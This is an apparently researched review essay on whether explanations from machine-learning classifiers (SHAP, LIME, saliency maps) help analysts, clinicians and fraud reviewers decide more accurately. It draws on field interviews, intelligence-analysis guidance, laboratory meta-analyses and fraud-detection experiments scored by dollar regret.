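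One of these interviews revealed a possible feedback problem. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong label and the maintainer treats her decision as the truth, the wrong label can enter the training data as if an expert had confirmed it. The maintainer did sometimes redo an analysis before using a case, which would catch some of these mistakes.

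### Highlights that raised new questions

Explanations can confuse an analyst even when they appear inside the material she is already reading. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. A neural network predicted whether each file of Python source code implemented machine learning, so that analysts who test software could find parts that needed extra checks. The researchers used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in each file that counted for or against the prediction.

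SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the prediction while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. The researchers had hoped that using both methods would make the explanations more robust, but the disagreements confused users. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had met the same problem, but they knew what the methods were, whereas the analysts here had trouble telling the explanation from the model. After the researchers explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes.

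Users did notice some odd behaviour. One asked whether the model should be relying on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all kinds of Python programs. That question is useful to the model's developers, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether the file in front of her needs testing. In one screenshot, a file named "uses_np_no_ml.py" has a score of 87.4% for machine learning. If the name is accurate, the file uses a common mathematics library and contains no machine learning, and an analyst could find that out by opening it, without any highlights.

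Users found inspecting highlighted words file by file burdensome and asked for higher-level explanations that would not interrupt their work. They also said that having any explanation at all was helpful and made them more confident in using AI. Suh and colleagues acknowledged that these were early impressions from demonstrations to sponsors and to people resembling the intended users, and that they had not run a formal evaluation. They did not report how many people took part.

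### Knowledge that the model does not have

Fieldwork in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and handle its alerts, helps explain why analysts ask for context. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's centre while building an AI assistant for it. The centre had 10 to 20 student analysts and two full-time ones. To sort alerts, they had to combine formal procedures with local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. An explanation computed from the model's inputs leaves out this local knowledge unless someone has recorded it as data.

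Another common complaint is that explanation tools fit poorly with local work. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the most persistent barriers are weak integration with existing tools, explanations that do not relate to security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

Intelligence analysts depend even more on context, because they may never learn the true answer. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, which draws on interviews with analysts, describes decisions that typically have no clear or obvious answer and rest on experience and awareness of the situation. Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) proposed a framework for explaining AI output to such people in *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, a report for CREST, which receives part of its funding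 from the UK's security and intelligence agencies. They treat explanation as a process in which two parties come to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The reason why features matter can take three forms:

- A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together.
- A belief gives a reason for the cluster.
- A policy justifies the belief and connects it to an action.

*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (2022) applies the framework to a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Several reports mention boxes travelling by yacht and van. Some describe the contents as machine parts or electrical goods, and another mentions shoeboxes of white powder. An analyst who believes that all the boxes contain the powder, and that the other descriptions are deliberately misleading, might ask for forensic reports on the recovered boxes. A colleague can agree that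 the boxes matter and still dispute that belief.

On the laptop, the cluster might be a word processor launching a script, a long command and a three-day-old domain. Either an attack or the new invoicing macro would explain it. A list of features gives the analyst at most the cluster. If she also has the two competing beliefs, she knows what to check next, because an attack should have left a suspicious email attachment and a macro should appear in the IT department's records. Those checks have likelihood ratios far from 1, so they could change her conclusion.

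Baber and colleagues derived CREST's guidelines from this framework, not from a trial with analysts, but the guidelines agree well with what the security practitioners asked for. Under these guidelines, explanations should include relevant causes and features, suit the audience, let the recipient take part and, where necessary, help her act. Baber and colleagues also observed that most AI systems merely transmit an explanation, whereas people explaining something to each other can object, ask for clarification, or ask what would happen if a feature were absent.

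The same alert can require different explanations for different people. The table applies the distinctions in these studies to the laptop.

| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model maintainer | Has the model learned the right pattern? | Features, confidence and errors over many cases |
| Analyst | What happened here, and what should I check? | The command, the domain's record and similar local cases |
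| Manager who receives her report | How likely is an attack, and what if she is wrong? | A probability, its basis and the costs |
| Court | Why do these facts show an attack? | A reconstruction that the other side can challenge |

### Having to justify a judgement

Analysts often need reasons that will satisfy someone else. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analytic reports, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions. If a classifier contributed to a judgement, an analyst can hardly meet these requirements without saying how often the classifier is wrong and what data it used, and a feature attribution provides neither piece of information.

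The directive also ties words to probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%. A laptop alert with a score of 0.97 but a true probability of 8.7% would therefore be "very unlikely" to be an attack. Independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that to a "roughly even chance", but if the score already fully reflected that evidence, the attack would still be "very unlikely". In the directive, "confidence" means how well the evidence supports a judgement, and analysts must not combine it with a probability in one sentence. Developers often call the score itself the model's confidence, so an analyst who copies the term into a report could mislead her readers.

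British guidance is similar. *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, expects analysts to evaluate their sources and record them clearly enough for an effective audit. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* advises analysts who replace a written report with an infographic to keep the research behind it, in case someone has questions later. For the laptop, the analyst would record where the domain's registration date came from and when they looked it up. Recording only "Domain age, 40% of the score" would leave a reviewer able to check only the model.

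The people who act on a judgement may be unable to see or query the classifier themselves, so the analyst has to explain what it contributed. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency), examines how to communicate intelligence that comes partly from machine learning to senior government decision-makers.

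A court requires more detail. Baber and colleagues note that the analyst has to reconstruct the situation fully enough for a judge, jury or barrister to see why she selected certain features and why they matter. The other side may reject either the choice of features or their relevance. In the exercise with the boxes, the case would rest on the belief that they contain white powder, which a laboratory test could establish but a ranking of features could not.

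The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including some that police use, to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its high-risk category for credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud. Many of the analysts who use classifiers therefore work outside this duty.

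Meeting such a duty does not make a judgement more accurate. In a guide for developers, CREST warns that people are very good at rationalising any combination of features, especially when it fits a story they already prefer. An analyst who has decided that the laptop is under attack can probably write a persuasive paragraph from whatever features the explanation lists. Writing down her reasons helps most if a reviewer can check them against the evidence and disagree.

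### What analysts say and what they do

In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, a Sandia presentation, Stracuzzi and Speed (2020) argue that the goal for analytical tools is better decisions and appropriate use. They criticise the assumption that people ignore these tools because they don't trust them, which leads developers to supply better predictions or more explanation and expect trust and good decisions to follow. People can use a tool badly even when they trust it, and can be influenced by one they say they distrust. Stracuzzi and Speed report that what users say about their trust often differs from how closely they follow a tool's recommendations.

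The interviews and the deployment fit that warning. Fifteen of Mink and colleagues' 18 participants liked the idea of seeing the most important features, yet the Sandia team rarely opened a display that showed them. The comparison is loose because these were different people and the display was hard to find. The Sandia analysts also had a file to examine and an established way of examining it, whereas the interviewees were imagining a tool that took none of their time.

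Watching analysts' decisions does not fully show what they need either. Stracuzzi and Speed give the example of a doctor who interprets a COVID-19 test alongside a patient's symptoms and history. If her diagnosis differs from the statistically best one, she may have given the test too much or too little weight, misjudged a symptom, considered something irrelevant, or learned from patients unlike those in the statistics. These mistakes call for different kinds of help, but an observer can't tell which she made without knowing how she weighed everything else.

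Analysts may also not ask for everything that would help them. Mink and colleagues report no requests for a list of the evidence the model has already counted, although an analyst needs one to combine an alert correctly with her own findings. The closest example is from the Sandia interviews, where one suggested use of the tool was to see which features the model already included, in order to decide whether to add new ones. If the model has already used a domain's age and an analyst looks it up herself, she can count it twice without suspecting a mistake, because the two findings agree.

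## Do explanations improve accuracy in laboratory experiments?

Practitioners may like explanations without making better decisions with them, so it takes an experiment to find out whether explanations improve accuracy. In most laboratory experiments, people are more accurate with a model's prediction than without it, but adding an explanation changes their accuracy very little. The main exceptions involve tasks that people do badly and the model does well. Most participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so the results are a better guide to how explanations affect people in general than to how trained analysts use them.

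### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Comparing people who see the same cases and predictions with and without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect, as in DARPA's tests. Adding a third group who see only the cases shows how much the predictions contribute.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made this separation within each person. Their 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the model or a few lines of reasoning from a language model. Participants rated their confidence at every stage.

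| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. The explanation lowered it by one point, which is well within chance (p = 0.96), but made people more confident (p = 0.01).

Explanations could help with some puzzles and hurt with others even if their average effect is near zero. In particular, they might expose the model's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues looked for this in 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the model's. When the model was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after participants saw the explanation. When the model was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. This is a net loss of about three correct answers out of 206, so the explanations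 neither helped nor hurt much.

With only 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Participants had also answered twice before seeing the explanation, which may have made them less willing to reconsider. Cohen and colleagues' second experiment avoids that problem because each of its 100 students saw only one kind of assistance. Accuracy was 24.6% for those who worked alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the four groups with help from a model. One of these groups saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw written reasons, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for each answer. The differences among the four could have been due to chance.

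The rise in confidence in the first experiment is a reason to be wary of two easier methods that researchers often use to evaluate explanations: asking people to predict what the model will do, and asking them to rate how clear, helpful or trustworthy an explanation is. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested both methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), using a task in which people judged the fat content of food from pictures. Neither people's success at predicting the model nor their ratings indicated which explanations would help them make the actual decision.

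The laptop alerts show why predicting the model is a different skill from recognising its errors. An analyst could learn exactly how the classifier treats new domains and predict every alert it raises, including the 999 false ones. If she then agreed with the classifier every time, she would be right on 95 of the 1,094 alerts. To do better, she has to recognise which alerts are false.

### Few explanations reach this test

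Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a research database for papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They found 18,254, of which 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

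The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search was narrow. The search terms included "human experiment" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", so a paper that used only that last phrase in its abstract would not have been among the 253. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that about one in five evaluated their methods with users. Nadeem and colleagues' figure for computer security, 14%, is much closer to that than to 0.7%. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only 7%.

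However, these studies do not necessarily measure accuracy. Suh and colleagues counted any evaluation involving people, and many of the 128 papers asked participants only whether they found something explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly bad. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Researchers who say they tested an explanation with users may therefore mean only that a few people approved of it.

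### Pooled results

Several researchers have combined the results of the experiments that measure performance. Because the tasks differ, they express each result as a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of participants' results. Hedges' g is a version that also corrects for small samples.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect (95% interval) |
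|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Prediction and explanation against unaided people | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with a model against unaided people | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with a model against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

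The first row, the direct test of explanations, comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). They started with 393 articles and found 33 with a user study that reported how well people did the task. They kept the nine that used classification tasks, reported average accuracy, put different people in each group and gave enough detail to calculate an effect. These nine provided 11 comparisons between people with and without explanations, with 999 observations in all.

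If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.07 is a gain of 0.7 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a single new experiment would lie between −0.59 and 0.74, or from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7. They also counted a display of the model's confidence as an explanation, so the average partly reflects a simpler aid than a feature attribution or a rule.

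Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27, with 7,706 participants in the direct comparison. The additional gain from explanations was still small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the gain in the most careful experiments is probably smaller than the average. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example.

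Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether people and models achieve complementary performance, meaning that together they are more accurate than either is alone. They required every paper to report an original experiment with results for people alone, the model alone and the two together, and searched for work from January 2020 to June 2023. Their search produced 5,126 papers, and 74 of them qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. (Guo and colleagues describe the 370 as studies, which is a mistake.)

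On average, people did better with a model than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either when people alone beat the model (0.46), but worse than the model when the model alone beat people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which a model was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the model. For fake hotel reviews, their accuracy was 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was still lower than the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

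Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to either outcome. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because the conditions with and without explanations often came from different experiments with different tasks and models. They also found signs that journals favour studies in which a model helps people, so the 0.64 in the table may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the model.

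Giving participants feedback may matter more than the type of explanation they see. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In conditions with explanations but no such feedback, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30, from 24 effect sizes), although the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

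This result is plausible because people can hardly learn which explanations accompany the model's mistakes if they never discover those mistakes. But none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so another difference between the studies could explain the result. An intelligence analyst who may never learn the true answer is in much the same position as participants without feedback.

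### Following the model or judging it

Three much-cited experiments reached different conclusions about explanations, largely because their models outperformed the participants by different amounts. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People do this badly without help, and the model did it much better. Explanations alone improved participants' accuracy only slightly, while showing them the model's predictions improved it a great deal. Adding explanations to the predictions raised accuracy further, by about as much as adding a simple statement that the model performed strongly.

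Even with gains of this kind, the model alone may be more accurate than the person and model together, in which case the best way to improve decisions is to remove the person. Gagan Bansal and his colleagues therefore used models about as accurate as their participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). The tasks were to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw reasons for the model's preferred answer, reasons for its two most likely answers, or a display that switched between these two kinds of explanation.

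In Bansal's experiments, participants and the model were more accurate together than either was alone, but adding explanations did not increase this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's prediction whether or not it was correct. This is a serious objection to using an explanation's popularity, or people's agreement with the model, as evidence that the explanation works.

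Yasmeen Alufaisan and her colleagues compared all three conditions in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). Participants worked alone, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a rule that gave sufficient conditions for it. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and to judge people's incomes from census data. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that the rules improved it further. Participants had some ability to tell when the model was right, and the rules did not noticeably improve that ability. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, this experiment showed the most negative effect of adding an explanation, and people who predicted reoffending with the rules did worse than those who worked alone.

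Overall accuracy does not show whether an explanation helped people judge the model or just made them follow it. It helps to split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × r

Here m is the share of the model's predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions that people accept, and r is the share of wrong predictions that people replace with the right answer. Overreliance (accepting wrong predictions) lowers r, and underreliance (rejecting right ones) lowers a.

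In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, the model's accuracy (m) was 0.6. Students who saw written reasons accepted 84.2% of the right predictions and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.0%. Students who saw the model's probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right predictions and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 60.5%. With 20 people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant, but they illustrate how two displays can lead to different mistakes even when overall accuracy is similar.

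In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 tutors and online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Adding written reasons or highlighted phrases to the model's verdict did not significantly improve accuracy. Written reasons also increased overreliance, while highlights did not. Participants spent an average of 6 to 7 seconds on each judgement when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation. Explanations can improve accuracy on other tasks. When Cohen and colleagues used LSAT questions, a language model's written reasons raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%.

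More trust in a model can raise people's accuracy even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose people choose between two answers, and an explanation makes them accept 10 more of every 100 right predictions and 10 more of every 100 wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, they gain 9 correct answers per 100 cases and lose 1, so their accuracy rises by 8 points. If the model is right 60% of the time, they gain 6 and lose 4, so their accuracy rises by only 2 points.

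In the laptop queue, the same explanation would lower the share of alerts the analyst judges correctly by about 8 points, because only 8.7% of the alerts are right. She would act on 9 or 10 more of the 95 real attacks, but also on 100 more of the 999 false alarms. The extra interruptions might still be worthwhile if a missed attack were harmful enough. A gain in a laboratory where the model is usually right is therefore poor evidence that the same explanation will help someone sort alerts that are mostly false.

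### How much the explanations could have helped

Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation of inputs she can already see. They also used this kind of agent to measure how much room for improvement a task leaves. They define three values. R is again the ideal agent's expected payoff, X is the features of the case, and D is the decisions people make without the explanation.

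- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where ∅ means that the agent knows only the base rate. It is the most that anyone could gain from examining the individual cases.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(D). It is the part of the available information that people's decisions do not already contain.
- The behavioural value is the average payoff of real people with the explanation minus the average payoff of real people without it.

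If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, all three values are differences in accuracy. Researchers can calculate the first from labelled cases before they recruit anyone, while the second also requires a sample of decisions people made without explanations. Neither depends on the explanation. For a particular explanation Z, Guo and colleagues calculate the complementary value as R(D, Z) − R(D), treating the explanation as the additional signal. Only the third, the behavioural value, requires an experiment in which people see the explanation, and it can be negative.

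They applied these measures to Lai and Tan's deceptive reviews and to Bansal's book and beer reviews. The behavioural values were as follows:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights on influential words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
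| Sentiment of book reviews | Reasons for the preferred answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Reasons for the preferred answer | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Reasons for both answers | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |

For the deceptive reviews, people's decisions without an explanation were worth only about 0.1 more than the base rate, or a fifth of the theoretic value. That left a human-complementary value of roughly 0.4. An ideal agent could have gained between 26% and 39% of this, or about 0.10 to 0.16, from either the similar reviews or the highlights on influential words alone. Real participants gained 0.08 and 0.10, so they seem to have got a good part of the possible gain.

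For the sentiment of book and beer reviews, people's decisions already reflected nearly all the information the explanations could provide. The only exception was the reasons for the model's preferred answer on book reviews, which could add a little. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book, so highlighting the word "delightful" gives them nothing new. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this result if applied before the experiment. They applied it after the results were known, so a successful forecast for a new task would be more convincing.

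The ceilings are also only estimates. A human-complementary value of 0.4, added to the 0.1 that people already had, implies a theoretic value of about 0.5. If half the hotel reviews were fake, this would mean that an ideal reader never makes a mistake, which seems too optimistic. With features as complicated as text, the estimate can be too high because the ideal agent memorises the sample. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by grouping similar texts and checking the result on held-out cases. The behavioural values don't depend on the ceilings.

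An organisation could make such an estimate before it buys or builds an explanation tool if it has records of the decisions its analysts made without explanations and of the true outcomes. If analysts already recognise nearly all the false alarms that explanations would help them find, the tool is unlikely to make them more accurate.

### Why random highlights also helped

Missing information can explain why accuracy did not improve in the sentiment experiments, but not why highlighting random words helped with deceptive reviews. The random highlights contained no information about the review or the model, yet they raised accuracy by 0.07. Highlighting influential words raised it by 0.10, but the intervals overlap, so little, if any, of that gain can clearly be attributed to the choice of words.

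The most likely reason is that any highlighting made the model look more capable, so people followed it more often. This would improve their accuracy because the model was better at the task than they were. This account also fits Lai and Tan's finding that a statement about the model's strong performance worked about as well as an explanation. Another possibility is that coloured words made people read more carefully. Without the random highlights, researchers would have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to the content of the explanation. Random explanations serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, but few experiments include them.

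In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw the same model's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map. The map came from that model, from a flawed model that had learned to use background brightness, or from a random process that coloured areas away from the face. Another group saw no map, but the display introduced the model as a teammate called Pat who "isn't perfect".

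| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the flawed model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat" | 8.0 |

None of the maps made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone. The errors were in the order one would expect if better explanations helped, but the differences were small, and giving the model a name worked as well as showing its own map. Each group had about 83 people, which gave the researchers a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

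Random maps did not help here, although random highlights did help with hotel reviews. One reason may be that people who saw only the prediction were already as accurate as the model (average error 8.5 years), so following it more closely would have improved their accuracy little. The maps also did not significantly change how closely people followed the model, even when its prediction was poor.

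Participants also gave bad explanations fairly high ratings. Chu and colleagues asked them how understandable and reasonable the maps were, on a scale up to 7. The model's own maps averaged 5.37, the flawed model's 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some participants did notice that the random maps were in the wrong place. One of them wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but followed it anyway because "the ages sound mostly correct".

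## Do explanations improve the decisions of professionals?

Fraud analysts, security staff and doctors know things about their cases that students and online workers do not, so they might make better use of an explanation. Testing this requires an application-grounded study, in which professionals do their real task with real data. Two such studies in fraud detection give no good evidence that analysts decide better with explanations than with the model's score alone. Medical experiments have had more participants. Explanations helped in some and made no clear difference in others, and in one large trial they did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

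### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used a real online retailer's fraud detection system. A model made of many decision trees scored each payment, and analysts decided on the payments with inconclusive scores. Three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 past payments whose true outcomes the researchers knew.

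The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, that had moved the score most, shown in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models, and looked the same on the screen.

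| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per decision | Accuracy if 15% were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
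| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With only the payment details, the analysts were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, they were about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to about 51%. Adding explanations restored between 5 and 9 of those points.

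That recovery may be due to chance, because no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone. The researchers used 200 payments for each of the early stages and 300 for each explanation method, choosing 300 to detect differences of 15 percentage points. Even the drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant only because they had set the threshold at 10%.

Jesus and colleagues suggested that the score may have hurt the analysts' decisions because these payments lay close to the model's decision threshold. The score also reduced agreement between the analysts. On the payments that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed on average 77% of the time with the details alone, 63% with the score and 85% with LIME. But LIME's lists drew on only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the lists, so the analysts may have agreed more because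 they kept seeing the same feature. They also gave LIME the worst ratings for helping them decide faster.

The finding that payment details alone were best also depends on the artificial share of fraud in the sample. About 15% of the payments that this retailer's analysts actually review are fraudulent. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, applies the analysts' rates of catching frauds and declining genuine payments to a queue with that share. All three explanation methods then do better than the details alone. This is not a prediction, because the analysts might have behaved differently with fewer frauds in the queue.

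### Repeating the study under working conditions

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but changed the unrealistic parts of its design. They argued that a convincing test needs real data, real users, a real task with a measure that reflects the organisation's goals, and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation.

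The model scored payments from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved those below 500 (82% of all payments) and declined those above 617 (3%). Analysts reviewed the rest. The researchers kept the true fraud rate of 15% and gave analysts payments they had not seen before. As in their normal work, the analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague who might contact the customer.

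Two other conditions were placebos, like the random highlights on the hotel reviews. In one, the explanation listed six of the model's input features, picked at random. In the other, it listed true facts unrelated to fraud, such as the house number or whether the amount contained a 4.

### Counting errors in dollars

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer loses more from a fraudulent order for a laptop than from one for a phone case, and may lose a good customer if it declines a genuine payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured decisions by Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost:

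PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of genuine payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all genuine payments]

The symbols stand for estimates that the researchers based on the retailer's data and on conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the present payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a declined customer gives up on this purchase.
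- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a declined customer never comes back.
- α = 3 is the cost of letting a fraud through, as a multiple of the payment. (The paper prints −3 but uses it as a penalty.)

A genuine payment is therefore worth 4 times its value to the retailer. Declining it by mistake costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraud costs 3 times its value. Suppose an analyst reviews three payments:

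| Payment | Decision | Revenue lost | Revenue possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, $200 | Approved | $0 | $800 |
| Genuine, $50 | Declined | $40 | $200 |
| Fraudulent, $20 | Approved | $60 | $0 |
| Total | | $100 | $1,000 |

Her PDR is 100/1,000, or 10%. If she had declined the $200 payment and approved the $50 one, she would still have made one correct decision out of three, but the loss would have been $160 + $60 = $220 and the PDR 22%. If she had escalated the $50 payment instead of declining it, the PDR would have fallen to 6%, because Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst is always right. They added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation.

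Given these costs, an analyst should decline a payment when the probability of fraud is above 21%. If that probability is p, approving loses 3p times the payment on average and declining loses 0.8(1 − p) times the payment, and the two losses are equal when p is about 21%. The average payment in this queue has a 15% probability of fraud, a little below that threshold, so an analyst needs only modest evidence of fraud to justify declining one.

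### What the explanations added

Each row of the table below rests on 500 payments.

| What analysts saw | PDR | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
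| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score helped, raising accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03) and saving 28 seconds per decision. The analysts caught about as many frauds as before but declined fewer genuine payments. Declining a genuine payment costs less than approving a fraudulent one, so PDR improved by only 0.6 points, which is well within chance.

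None of the explanations significantly improved PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone, and PDR was slightly worse with every one of them. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts significantly, by 16 and 14 seconds. The random and irrelevant lists did about as well as the real ones. No combination of other plausible costs that the researchers tried in the formula produced a significant difference between any two conditions.

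Accuracy would have been a poor measure of performance here. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. But if frauds and genuine payments had the same average value, that policy would have had a PDR of 3 × 0.15 / (4 × 0.85), or about 13%, worse than any PDR in the table.

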